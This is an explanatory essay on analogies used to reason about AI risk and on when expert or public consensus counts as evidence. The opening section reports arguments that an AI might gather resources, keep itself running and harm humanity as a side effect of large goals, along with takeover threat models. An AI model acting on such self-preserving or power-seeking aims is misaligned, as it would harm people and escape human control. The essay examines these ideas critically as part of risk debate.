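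To apply the gorilla analogy to AI, we need to know what gave people their power. Intelligence was part of it, but people also built up knowledge over generations and cooperated in large numbers. One unarmed person is no threat to a gorilla, however clever. People probably about as clever as we are lived in Africa for many thousands of years without endangering gorillas. The danger came with farms, guns, roads and a huge human population.

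This makes the comparison more worrying in one way, because a language model starts with much of humanity's written knowledge and its developer can run thousands of copies that work together. But it also suggests that superior intelligence alone is not enough. An AI with no money, machinery or human helpers would be more like the person alone in the forest, at least until it acquired some.

Much of the harm to gorillas also came from competition for land. Farmers who clear a forest usually have nothing against gorillas, but they want the land the gorillas live on. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly expect an AI to kill people as a side effect of pursuing something else. The AI would need aims so large that pursuing them used up what people need, and it would have to care too little about people to stop. We can't learn from the history of gorillas whether an AI would have such aims.

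Sceptics point out that people want territory, food, status and children because natural selection favoured ancestors who wanted them, and that no AI has such ancestors. A common reply is that an AI with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to gather resources and keep itself running, because both would help it reach the goal. It could also pick up human ambitions from the text it learns from. Either is possible, but the argument then depends on a claim about the goals of AI systems, and the comparison with gorillas provides no evidence for that claim.

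The most important difference is that gorillas did not create people. They could not choose what humans would want, or test early humans and change the ones that seemed dangerous. Developers can do both with AI, though they may do so badly. How reassuring this is depends on how well training controls an AI's goals, which the evolution analogy also leaves open.

In some other analogies, the weaker party does well. Toddlers depend completely on more capable adults, and most of them thrive. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through a middle stage in which nobody could easily shut it down but it could not easily take over the world, and they offer Microsoft as an example. But parents usually love their children, and Microsoft consists of people who would refuse to help exterminate humanity. In both cases the weaker party is safe largely because of what the stronger one wants, so neither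 should much reassure someone who doubts that an AI would want the right things.

Some analogies compare AI to things nobody has observed. To argue that slow progress would not make AI safe, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine people raising dragons. Whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly, they will one day look at each other, nod and "roast you". Barnett and colleagues object that nobody knows whether slow-growing dragons are safer, because dragons do not exist. The objection is fair, but it also applies to one of their own examples, in which people use genetic engineering to become more intelligent over many generations. They expect society to notice and correct problems along the way, but nobody has observed that either. Writers can use both stories to explain what they mean, but not as evidence for it.

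### Nuclear technology

The nuclear comparison is different because people mostly use it to decide how to govern AI, once they accept that AI could do enormous harm. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works cover the early years of a powerful technology, strategy between rival countries, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

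Physicists discovered fission in 1938, and the United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945. In between, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade colleagues to keep their fission research secret, with limited success. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, had very strict security, but Soviet spies still obtained its ideas. Toby Ord concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work until they are close to a dangerous system, because secrecy would not keep rivals far enough behind to leave time for it. This lesson carries over fairly well because it depends much more on how spies and rival governments behave when a secret is valuable than on nuclear physics.

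After the Second World War, the Baruch Plan proposed giving an international organisation control of nuclear raw materials and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, seeing it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, infer that a treaty that locks in one country's lead in AI will not look fair to its rivals. They add that the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

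Scholars also suggest copying particular institutions. Many discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets safety standards and checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. For domestic regulation, Wasil and colleagues recommend adopting a rule from nuclear safety that would require developers to show that certain risks are below a set limit. Regulators could then stop a system without first proving that it is dangerous.

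The main obstacle to an AI inspectorate is that model weights can be copied. Inspectors can weigh and count nuclear material, and any theft reduces the amount left. A model with 200 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, is a 400-gigabyte file. Somebody could copy it in under an hour over a connection that carries one gigabit a second, and the original would still be there. Many scholars therefore propose controlling AI chips as governments control uranium. Chips are physical objects and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, but they are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation.

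Governments controlled nuclear technology from early on, while private companies build most advanced AI, so an AI treaty between states would also have to bind firms. The bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 showed everybody what nuclear weapons could do, but governments have no comparable agreement about the risks of AI. Most scholars in the review also reject the phrase "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, since AI has many uses besides weapons.

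Hatz argues that the comparison is useful despite these differences. Concepts from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence, help people describe rivalry over AI even when the details differ. Failures such as the Baruch Plan serve as warnings, and past proposals that bold make it easier to discuss bold ones for AI. This last use works even if the two technologies have little in common. Treating a past failure as a warning requires more similarity than Hatz suggests, because "this failed for the bomb, so it will fail for AI" is still an argument by analogy. The Baruch Plan failed during the first years of the Cold War, so to predict that a similar plan for AI would fail, we need grounds for thinking that today's rivals distrust each other for similar reasons. We also don't know what would have happened if the offer had been fairer.

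### Electricity and "normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the picture of AI as "a separate species". Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity, computers and the internet. They consider even technologies that transform society, such as these, to be normal. They predicted that AI would take decades to have transformative effects, even if AI research moved much faster.

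For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, the benefits of electricity barely appeared in productivity statistics. Factory owners who electrified gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. They also had to change how they hired, trained and supervised workers, which they learned to do only through experiment. The delay arose because a general technology becomes productive when people reorganise their work around it, which takes far longer than buying it.

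Narayanan and Kapoor find the same delays with AI. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, mastered chess in hours because losing games did no harm. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades, since developers could not let them learn by crashing. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

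One objection is that AI may do some of the reorganising itself. Electricity could not redesign a factory, but an AI agent might plan a new workflow, write the software and train the staff. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) makes the related argument that electricity increased the power of existing people and companies, while some AI systems now make consequential decisions themselves. It also argues that comparing AI to a general technology leads regulators to concentrate on how people use a system, after its developers have made the most important choices.

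A stronger objection comes from nuclear history. Seven years passed between the discovery of fission and the destruction of two cities, and the bomb's effect did not depend on companies reorganising their work around it. Some technologies have their largest effects while only a handful of people have them. A gang could use AI to hack hospitals that had not adopted AI themselves. Slow adoption delays benefits that depend on millions of people changing how they work, but it gives much less protection against harm that a few people, or a few copies of an AI, could do.

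Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reply that risks, like benefits, arise when people deploy AI, and that many limits on its power lie outside the system. A model cannot remove these limits by improving its own design. For example, a drug still has to work in patients, and a bank still has to approve a payment. They therefore want societies to become more resilient, which would also help against attackers. They call their central thesis "a very weak claim", and it is hard to deny that several steps lie between a new capability and its effects. The prediction that these steps will take decades is much stronger, and evidence could refute it.

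Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restated the position in November. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but still think how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace more than the technology will. Their four main theses do not include a timescale. They also say that identifying an obstacle should be only the first step. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for example, the next question is whether testing can become faster. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and have begun testing it. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected papers written by leading AI agents.

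Faster AI research would not by itself refute the argument from electricity. If developing a capability takes five years and adopting it takes 20, making the research ten times faster cuts the total only from 25 years to 20.5. The argument fails if better AI also shortens adoption. One sign of this would be a steady fall in the time between the first model that does a job reliably and its routine use in most firms that need the job done. Another would be new companies, built around AI from the start, replacing established ones before they can adapt.

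Productivity is a more direct test. Researchers measured AI use in August 2024 and estimated that it raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent. That is a quarter of the share of work hours in which people used it, so at the same rate a 10 percent gain would require using it for 40 percent of work hours. If AI raised output per worker by 10 percent within two or three years, it would be hard to maintain that large effects take decades. However, hours of use would no longer be a good measure if agents did most of the work unsupervised. None of these measures would give warning of a disaster caused by a few users.

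### Who picks the comparison?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, has complained that people often choose analogies for AI risk because of the picture they evoke. His example is Ajeya Cotra's comparison of training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but could tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asks why she did not choose a golden retriever. The chimpanzee example shows that an animal can turn on the person who raised it, but showing that an AI is likely to do so requires a reason to think that AI is more like a chimpanzee than a retriever.

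Suppose each of the 55 comparisons in LawAI's list has a 10 percent chance of seeming to support a given conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true. If they are independent, the chance that at least one seems to support it is 99.7 percent (1 − 0.9⁵⁵). Someone free to pick from the whole list will nearly always find one that seems to support the conclusion, so by Bayes's rule, finding one is hardly any evidence for it.

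The same charge applies to people who want to reassure us. "It's just a tool" and "it's like a toaster" bring to mind things nobody fears. *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026) treats the word "normal" as a rhetorical choice. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but they thought it would not make clear that they were offering an alternative to the view that AI is exceptional. Barnett and colleagues chose the example of a colleague who brings cookies to the office, but they could have chosen a con artist who is charming until he gets the money. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues warn of an "analogy trap" in AI policy but then call AI a gorilla themselves.

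Narayanan and Kapoor can partly defend their analogy because they draw it from a whole class, general-purpose technologies, and not just one convenient member. Adoption took decades in the cases they cite. This is better than choosing an animal for its temperament, but it doesn't settle the argument, since their opponents deny that superhuman AI would belong in that class.

The history of a comparison is a poor reason to reject it. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), trace today's debates to 1990s science fiction in which machines with their own goals either eliminate humanity or serve it. That history may explain why people find a rival superintelligence easy to imagine, but it doesn't make one less likely. Jules Verne wrote about a submarine, and this didn't make submarines any less possible.

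Barnett would prefer detailed arguments about AI itself. This is good advice where such arguments are available, such as those about how gradient descent differs from evolution. But he also expects future AIs to fit into human society because developers already train today's models to be helpful. This is also an analogy, from current models to future ones. Current models are a much closer comparison than chimpanzees, but a superhuman AI might differ from them in the ways that matter most.

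### What comparisons do to audiences

Comparisons can affect decisions even when they are poor evidence. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of other people's pictures, which would suggest copyright infringement. Critics replied that the programs are more like an art inspector who measures every picture, which could support the view that the training is lawful. Whether the programs store copies is a question of fact, and the collage comparison is misleading if they don't. This counts against LawAI's view that a metaphor can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose.

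Whether a metaphor by itself changes what people want governments to do is less clear. In the best-known experiment, from 2011, participants who read that crime was a "beast" favoured law enforcement more than those who read that it was a "virus", who put more emphasis on measures like those used in public health. LawAI adds that most people in both groups still preferred law enforcement, a detail many summaries omit. The virus metaphor only made that majority smaller.

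*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) asked Americans for their own metaphors for AI and collected 11,790 valid answers between May 2023 and August 2024. The most common were a tool and a brain, at 10 percent each, followed by a search engine at 9 percent. Animals made up 2 percent and thieves 0.5 percent. The 20 main groups included neither nuclear weapons nor a rival intelligent species, so the comparisons experts argue about were not the ones that first came to most people's minds.

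Over that period, metaphors that made AI seem human became 34 percent more common. A measure of how warm the metaphors were rose by 41 percent, while a similar measure of competence fell by 8 percent. Demographic facts, the date and how much people used AI explained 12 percent of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors and what they implied about AI raised this to 21 percent. This does not show that metaphors create trust, because people who already trust AI may be more likely to call it a friend.

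Experiments can test whether framing causes people to judge AI differently. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), researchers described a travel-planning system with metaphors that suggested different levels of warmth and competence, though every participant was in fact chatting with a person. Participants rated the system more highly when the metaphor suggested less competence, presumably because it then exceeded their expectations. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) found that people supported some rights more when a statement implied them ("No one should be able to turn off or kill AI programs") than when it said outright that robots should have a right. A smaller, demographically representative sample of 164 Americans showed similar trends.

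Many critics assume that language has large effects on how people see AI. After President Trump proposed renaming AI "super intelligence", Sinha (2026) wrote in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that the terms we use "actively distort our cognitive understanding". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested one version of this assumption on 815 Americans. Of these, 718 read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Some versions used human-like language, such as saying that models "think", and others gave the same information without it.

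The human-like language made little or no difference. The researchers measured 13 opinions, including who is to blame for harm and whether AI will replace doctors. The evidence favoured no effect on 12 of them and was inconclusive on the other. A small effect is still possible, as is a larger one from years of hearing such language. The experiment also tested word choice, not an extended comparison with gorillas or electricity, so it does not show that those comparisons are harmless.

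The remaining 97 participants read articles that openly warned of catastrophe, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if their views had changed than if they had not. They also had less confidence in safety testing. The same ratio for that change was about 37, but this result is less secure because the questions changed after the reading. The articles contained arguments and facts as well as the nuclear comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the change the comparison caused. The results were too weak to show whether the articles had changed anyone's mind about whether people might lose control of AI.

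## When agreement is a reason to believe

Agreement can be excellent evidence or none at all, depending mostly on who agrees and how they came to agree. For example, a frightening article can change many people's minds at once. Each reader may then notice how many others agree and become more confident, although nobody has learned anything new since reading it.

### Three things people call consensus

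Someone who says "everybody agrees" may mean that the people who studied a question reached the same answer, as astronomers do about the date of the next solar eclipse. They may mean only that most people share an opinion, whether or not they have studied the question. A Gallup poll measures this kind of opinion, which is why Turing thought it absurd to use one to settle whether machines can think. The speaker may also mean that people seem to agree, which can be true even when people actually disagree.

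Psychologists have described two common mistakes about what other people think. The false consensus effect is the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's own views. Someone who finds AI overrated, and whose friends agree, can easily assume that most people do too. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately doubt something but go along with it because each thinks the others believe it. For example, students who are lost in a lecture often ask no questions because nobody else is asking any.

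Experts sometimes pretend to agree. In 1956 leading geneticists drafted a report for the US National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of radiation, and hid major disagreements about which doses were safe. According to the philosopher Boaz Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?*, which draws on work by John Beatty, they did this because they worried that physicists would claim expertise on radiation safety if geneticists looked divided, and because they thought the public could not cope well with scientific uncertainty.

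Real agreement among people who have studied a subject can mislead too. Most people who spend years on astrology believe in it, largely because those who think it is nonsense never start. Similarly, people who expect AI to be dangerous are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers, and people who expect it to disappoint are less likely to work on building it.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

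In 1785, the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for trusting a majority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the modern version. An odd number of judges (to avoid ties) votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each judge has the same chance of being right, above 50 percent, and that chance doesn't depend on whether the others are right. Under these conditions, the majority in a larger group is more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches 100 percent as the group grows.

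With three judges, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are. If p is each judge's chance of being right, then:

chance that the majority is right = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

When p is 0.6, this is 0.216 + 0.432, or about 65 percent. For a bigger group, the calculation adds the chances of every result in which more than half the judges are right.

| Number of judges | Each right 40% of the time | Each right 51% of the time | Each right 60% of the time |
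|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 51% | 60% |
| 3 | 35% | 51% | 65% |
| 11 | 25% | 53% | 75% |
| 101 | 2% | 58% | 98% |
| 1,001 | less than 0.1% | 74% | more than 99.9% |

With 101 judges who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time. A large vote therefore amplifies each judge's slight tendency toward truth or error.

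Even experts may not be right more than 50 percent of the time. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts judging under uncertainty are not significantly more accurate than novices, or even than chance. This is too pessimistic as a general rule, since it doesn't hold for astronomers predicting an eclipse, but it is a serious possibility for long-range forecasts, where feedback is scarce.

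We can also use Condorcet's assumptions to interpret a divided vote. If each judge is right 60 percent of the time, one vote for an answer has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 (60 ÷ 40), and a vote against cancels it. A result of 6 to 5 is therefore no stronger evidence than a single judge's vote. A result of 60 to 41 leaves 19 votes uncancelled and has a likelihood ratio of about 2,200 (1.5¹⁹).

### Copies and shared evidence

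All these figures assume that the judges are independent. The experienced engineer's prediction had a likelihood ratio of 3, enough to raise somebody's confidence from 10 percent to 25 percent that an AI system could run a small company. If three such engineers study the system separately and all make that prediction, the combined ratio is 27 (3 × 3 × 3) and confidence rises to 75 percent. If one engineer studies it and the other two repeat the prediction, the ratio is still 3 and confidence should rise only to 25 percent. A reader who sees three names under the prediction can't tell which happened.

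Most real groups fall somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians measure how closely two people's judgments go together by their correlation, written ρ, which is 0 when the judgments are unrelated and 1 when they always match. If every pair in a group of n judges has the same correlation, then:

effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 100 judges with a correlation of 0.2, this gives 100 ÷ 20.8, or an effective number of about 4.8. Adding 900 more judges hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 here. The formula is exact for the random error in an average of the judges' estimates, but it is only a rough guide to majority votes, which also depend on the pattern of the mistakes.

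A modest amount of copying can produce a correlation of 0.2. In one model that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, everyone copies the same opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judges alone. If all the judges are equally accurate, the correlation between two followers is the square of that probability, so copying the leader 45 percent of the time gives a correlation of about 0.2.

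Judges who never copy one another can still make the same mistakes. A secret ballot stops jurors from following one another's votes, but they have all heard the same witnesses, and they may think alike or be sitting in the same overheated room. Suppose the evidence at trial is misleading one time in five. Each juror has a 70 percent chance of being right when the evidence is sound, but only 20 percent when it is misleading. Overall, each juror is right 60 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2), the same as each of the judges who reached 98 percent together. But a majority of 101 jurors is right only about 80 percent of the time, because nearly every large jury goes wrong when the evidence is misleading. Adding more jurors would not raise the figure above 80 percent.

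This is a problem when applying Condorcet's theorem to experts on AI. If the experts have all read the same misleading test results, they can all be mistaken, however carefully each of them thought. A different kind of evidence would then help more than additional experts.

### Goldman on choosing between experts

Most people cannot check an expert's reasoning for themselves. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He lists five kinds of evidence:

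1. the arguments the two experts give
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. what other experts think of their competence, including their qualifications
4. their interests and biases
5. their past record

A novice who cannot judge the arguments directly may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater expertise, but warns that a polished debater can give the same impression without knowing more.

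He is wary of counting heads. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's own opinion. Goldman proves this with Bayes's rule. Once we know that a first expert believes a claim, a second expert's agreement multiplies the odds by:

chance that the second agrees if the first is right ÷ chance that the second agrees if the first is wrong

A follower who agrees 80 percent of the time whether the first expert is right or wrong contributes a factor of 1. Suppose instead that the second expert checks the first one's work, and agrees 90 percent of the time when the conclusion is right and 30 percent when it is wrong. The factor is then 3, as much as the independent engineers contributed, even though the second expert started from the first one's conclusion. So people who read each other's work can still add evidence, if they are more likely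 to object when it is wrong.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general, and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Followers' choice of whom to follow can be informative. If people with a good record of choosing doctors all choose the same one, their choice is evidence that the doctor is good, even if they then repeat everything the doctor says. But this evidence concerns the doctor's general ability, and it should not count again each time a patient repeats a diagnosis.

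Interests are often the easiest of the five to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by nonprofits, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have paid for studies of more promising drugs, so the gap does not prove bias. A novice who knows about the gap should still give less weight to a favourable result that a company paid for. The same caution applies to AI companies that publish research on their own products and to groups that campaign against AI and publish research on its dangers.

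Goldman thinks experts' past records may be the best evidence. He argues that novices who can't judge an expert's answer when it is given can sometimes check it later without learning the subject, because a hard question can become easy. In 2001 only a specialist could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. The same method works for a forecaster who said in 2024 what AI would be able to do by 2026, but not for one whose only prediction concerns superintelligence.

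### Miller on consensus and knowledge

Miller looks at communities of experts instead of individuals. He argues that a consensus is probably knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation of why people agree. Usually there are other possible explanations, such as fear, money, a shared prejudice or luck. In the Soviet Union, biologists risked being sent to the Gulag if they did not support Trofim Lysenko's theory of adaptation, so agreement among them was no evidence for the theory.

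He gives three conditions, which a group can meet to varying degrees. First, its members must mean the same thing by the claim they agree on and share standards of evidence. A 1994 United Nations conference on population in Cairo reached a consensus partly by leaving terms such as "reproductive rights" open to different readings. Similarly, two AI researchers who both expect "human-level AI" by 2035 may disagree about nearly everything if one means a program that passes exams and the other means a robot that can do any job.

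Second, several different kinds of evidence must seem to point the same way, with no contrary evidence ignored or suppressed. Different methods are less likely to mislead everybody in the same direction, and the jurors lacked this protection. Miller compares such agreement to seeing the same pattern through different types of microscope.

Third, the people who agree must be socially diverse. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer, backed by population studies and chemical analysis of the smoke. The evidence looks varied and consistent, but if tobacco companies supported all the studies, knowledge is no longer the best explanation of the agreement. A consensus that included researchers without such ties, and both smokers and non-smokers, would be harder to explain by anything other than knowledge.

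People with varied backgrounds can still agree on something false, because their separate biases can happen to favour the same error. For about 30 years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the theory that bacteria caused them, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in, and drug companies earned more from antacids taken continuously than they could from a single course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics, and in 2005 he and Robin Warren won the Nobel Prize in Medicine. The consensus was already suspect by Miller's second condition, because doctors had dismissed repeated challenges.

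Miller does not require a consensus to be unanimous. If each of 100 scientists is independently 95 percent likely to accept a claim, the chance that all of them do is 0.6 percent, although more than 90 almost certainly will. A few scientists still deny that HIV causes AIDS, but it would be silly to conclude that there is no consensus.

He also points out that the members of a group can agree to let a position stand as the group's view, and defend it when they speak for the group, even if not all of them believe it. This matters when counting signatures on a joint statement about AI, because a signer may believe every word or may only think the statement is close enough for the signers to act on together.

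### Elite common sense

Checking the arguments, interests and records of the experts on every question that matters would take years. In *Common sense as a prior* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead recommends a more general policy of believing what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they were trying to be accurate and had your evidence. He calls their combined standards of reasoning "elite common sense".

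Widely accepted signs of trustworthiness include success in science, business or any competitive field that rewards accurate predictions. As a rough guide, Beckstead suggests the top tenth of people with an education like that of the Ivy League, a group of prestigious American universities. He warns against simply choosing people who impress you, because they probably share your blind spots. Where these people would defer to specialists, as they would to physicists about physics, it makes sense to do the same.

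Unlike following the majority, the policy allows you to disagree with what the elite currently think, but only if you have grounds for expecting that they would change their minds if they saw your evidence. Beckstead's practical test is to try to convince a varied group of capable people, which is harder than beating them in an argument. A brilliant creationist could easily beat an ordinary high school student in a debate about evolution, but the student should hardly change his mind, since he knows that other defenders of evolution could easily beat the creationist.

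Beckstead also gives more weight to people's conclusions than to the reasons they offer. In Java, villagers treated children's night blindness by dripping the juice of lightly roasted lamb's liver into their eyes. Researchers saw that the villagers then fed the child the rest of the liver, which the villagers did not consider part of the cure. Liver is rich in vitamin A, which prevents that kind of blindness. The villagers were right that the treatment worked, although they misunderstood why. But they learned that it worked by seeing children recover. Nobody has seen a superhuman AI turn out well or badly, so popular conclusions about one are unlikely to contain such hidden wisdom.

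Beckstead accepts that elite opinion is often wrong, but says what matters is how reliable it is compared with your own. If well-educated people are right about some kind of philosophical question only 55 percent of the time, their record is poor, but that gives you no reason to prefer your own judgment unless you have evidence that you do better.

He thinks his policy is weakest where ignoring conventional opinion could bring a large gain, would do little harm if it failed, and would soon prove right or wrong. That may be true for a founder with a strange idea for a small company, but not for a developer who ignores widespread warnings that a powerful AI system is dangerous. The developer's mistake could do great harm, mostly to other people, and might become clear only when it was too late to correct. The policy also works badly on subjects such as religion and politics, where few people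 try hard to be accurate and many refuse to consider arguments carefully. AI could become such a subject if people's views on it came to mark their political side.

### Yudkowsky's case against deference

Yudkowsky thinks most people badly underestimate the danger of AI, so he has obvious reasons to resist a rule of deference, but his objections still deserve an answer. He points to cases where he thinks the majority is plainly wrong, such as belief in God. Beckstead replies that few people try hard to hold accurate religious beliefs, and that people who show accepted signs of trustworthiness are more often atheists. In a 1998 survey, only 7 percent of respondents from the National Academy of Sciences said they believed in God. Yudkowsky asks in the comments who decided that scientists were the elite on this question, when an ordinary person might have named theologians or the Catholic Church.

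Yudkowsky's main complaint is that the rule makes it too easy to choose the elite after deciding on the answer. He suspects that AI experts have little motive to think clearly about the dangers of their own work, while someone else might say that the fate of the world gives them a strong one. Each could then present a preferred group as the real authority. Yudkowsky would rather say openly that people should make their best guess about whom to trust, and then argue about that guess. Beckstead answers that people should choose the signs of trustworthiness in advance and keep to them. This would prevent much of the abuse, but it does not settle which signs to choose.

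Another commenter, Wei Dai, described a case in which film executives had no access to the relevant opinion. Their studios supported the Blu-ray disc partly because of its copy protection, which one analyst had said would take ten years to crack. According to Dai, someone broke it about a month after the first protected discs appeared. Dai thought most professional cryptographers privately considered such systems hopeless, but the executives' paid consultants had no reason to say so. Dai advised asking, "if this system were easy to break, would these consultants have told us?" If the answer is no, their reassurance has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The same question applies to any company's reassurances that its AI is safe.

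People are poor judges of when they know better, which is a problem for Yudkowsky's alternative. He once suggested that elites might give a 40 percent chance that quantum mechanics describes a single world rather than many branching ones, and that the greater simplicity of many worlds should lower this to less than 1 percent. That change requires a likelihood ratio of more than 60. A reader objected that great physicists had considered the question for nearly a century without agreeing. Anyone that confident would have to believe that most of these physicists had never heard the argument, that they had nothing as strong on the other side, or that they were far less rational than the person disagreeing with them.

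In *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky warns that a sloppy thinker who looks for reasons to dismiss the experts "will detect inadequacy every time". Someone who uses academics' bad incentives as a reason to ignore physicists, doctors and economists alike has learned nothing about any of them, because the argument is worth something only if it would sometimes fail.

Part of the disagreement disappears if people keep two probabilities for a claim. *In defence of epistemic modesty* distinguishes how likely a claim seems on your own reasoning from how likely you think it is after considering other people's views. These might be 80 and 60 percent. It is usually more helpful to tell others the first number and act on the second. If everyone reports the second, each person's opinion already includes everyone else's, so anyone who adds the opinions up counts the same evidence many times. A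 community whose members all defer to one another could become unanimous because of one person's guess.

### When agreement can replace fresh evidence

In an American federal court, each side normally must prove the facts it relies on. Rule 201 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows an exception called judicial notice. A judge may accept a fact without proof if nobody could reasonably dispute it, either because people in the court's area generally know it or because anyone can readily look it up in a source whose accuracy is beyond reasonable question. For example, a judge could accept that the courthouse stands in a certain city, or that the sun set at 4:32 p.m. on the day of a robbery. A party who objects has a right to be heard, and in a criminal trial the jury may still reject the fact.

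A fact can qualify without being common knowledge, as the time of sunset on a particular day does. A popular belief does not qualify if people could reasonably dispute it, however many jurors share it.

Courts give agreement a smaller role when the subject is scientific. Goldman notes that from 1923 to 1993, under the governing test, an expert could testify only if the expert's method had gained "general acceptance" in its field. The Supreme Court then made general acceptance one of four factors for judges to consider. In both periods, agreement among scientists helped get testimony admitted, but the jury still had to decide how much to believe it.

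Medicine's well-known example of a fact that needs no new proof is that parachutes save lives. Smith and Pell's *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge* (2003), a mock-serious review, searched the medical literature for randomised trials of parachutes and found none. It satirises people who refuse to accept any other kind of evidence, since nobody concludes from the lack of trials that skydivers should jump without parachutes.

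The agreement that parachutes work is sound because plenty of evidence supports it. A person in free fall reaches about 55 metres per second, and a parachute reduces the landing speed to around 5.5. The impact energy is proportional to the square of the speed, so it falls by a factor of 100, to that of a jump from about a metre and a half. Anyone can check the physics, watch people land, or read what happened to those whose parachutes failed, so if the belief were wrong, someone would have found out.

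Another team ran a randomised trial in 2018 and found no statistically significant benefit from parachutes. The participants jumped only from small aircraft parked on the ground, and the researchers cautioned against applying the result to high-altitude jumps (ENTtoday, 2019). This trial was also satirical, but it illustrates a real problem. When people already believe that something works, those with the most to gain from it may refuse to go without it, which leaves the trial with people who hardly need it. METR had a milder version of this problem when programmers withheld the tasks on which they most wanted to use AI.

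We can therefore rely on agreement instead of gathering new evidence when the evidence already exists and anyone who doubted the claim could check it. A false consensus is less likely to last when people can check it, but somebody has to do the checking. Doctors could have tested the bacterial theory of ulcers much earlier, but most saw no need.

### Claims about AI that pass

Several statements about AI pass this test as easily as the one about parachutes. A model stops running when its chips lose power. Chatbots sometimes give false answers in fluent, confident prose. Developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line. Training can give an AI a goal its developers did not intend. Sceptics and people who are alarmed about AI can both take these as given, since anyone who doubts them can look up the experiments, read the code of a published model or question a chatbot.

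"AI cannot yet do this job" can be true when somebody says it and false a few months later, so it needs a date, unlike a claim about when the sun set on a past day. Many people seem to have personal experience that supports "AI saves programmers time", but METR's first trial showed that people can check this claim only by measuring the time, not by comparing impressions.

Other claims fail because few people can see the evidence. If ten employees of a company agree that its unreleased model is safe, they may have good evidence, but outsiders have to treat their agreement as testimony. Goldman's questions about the employees' interests and track records then apply. An outside evaluator with unrestricted access and the right to publish would add more evidence than another ten employees.

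Agreement alone is a poor reason to believe that "superhuman AI would wipe us out" or that "people will always be able to control AI". Nobody has observed a superhuman AI, and an error in either claim would not have come to light the way it would have if parachutes were useless. Expert opinion may still shift the probability of either claim somewhat if the experts are competent and reasonably independent, and surveys can at least establish what that opinion is. But someone who defends either claim by saying that everybody sensible accepts it still needs to give a doubter the argument for it.

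## What experts and the public agree on about AI, and how often they have been right

Surveys show that most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and that many AI researchers see serious risks in it. Researchers disagree widely about how likely AI is to kill everyone and when it will match people at most work. Forecasts whose dates have passed help show how far to trust such opinions, but only on questions that already have an answer.

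### What researchers worry about and what they think probable

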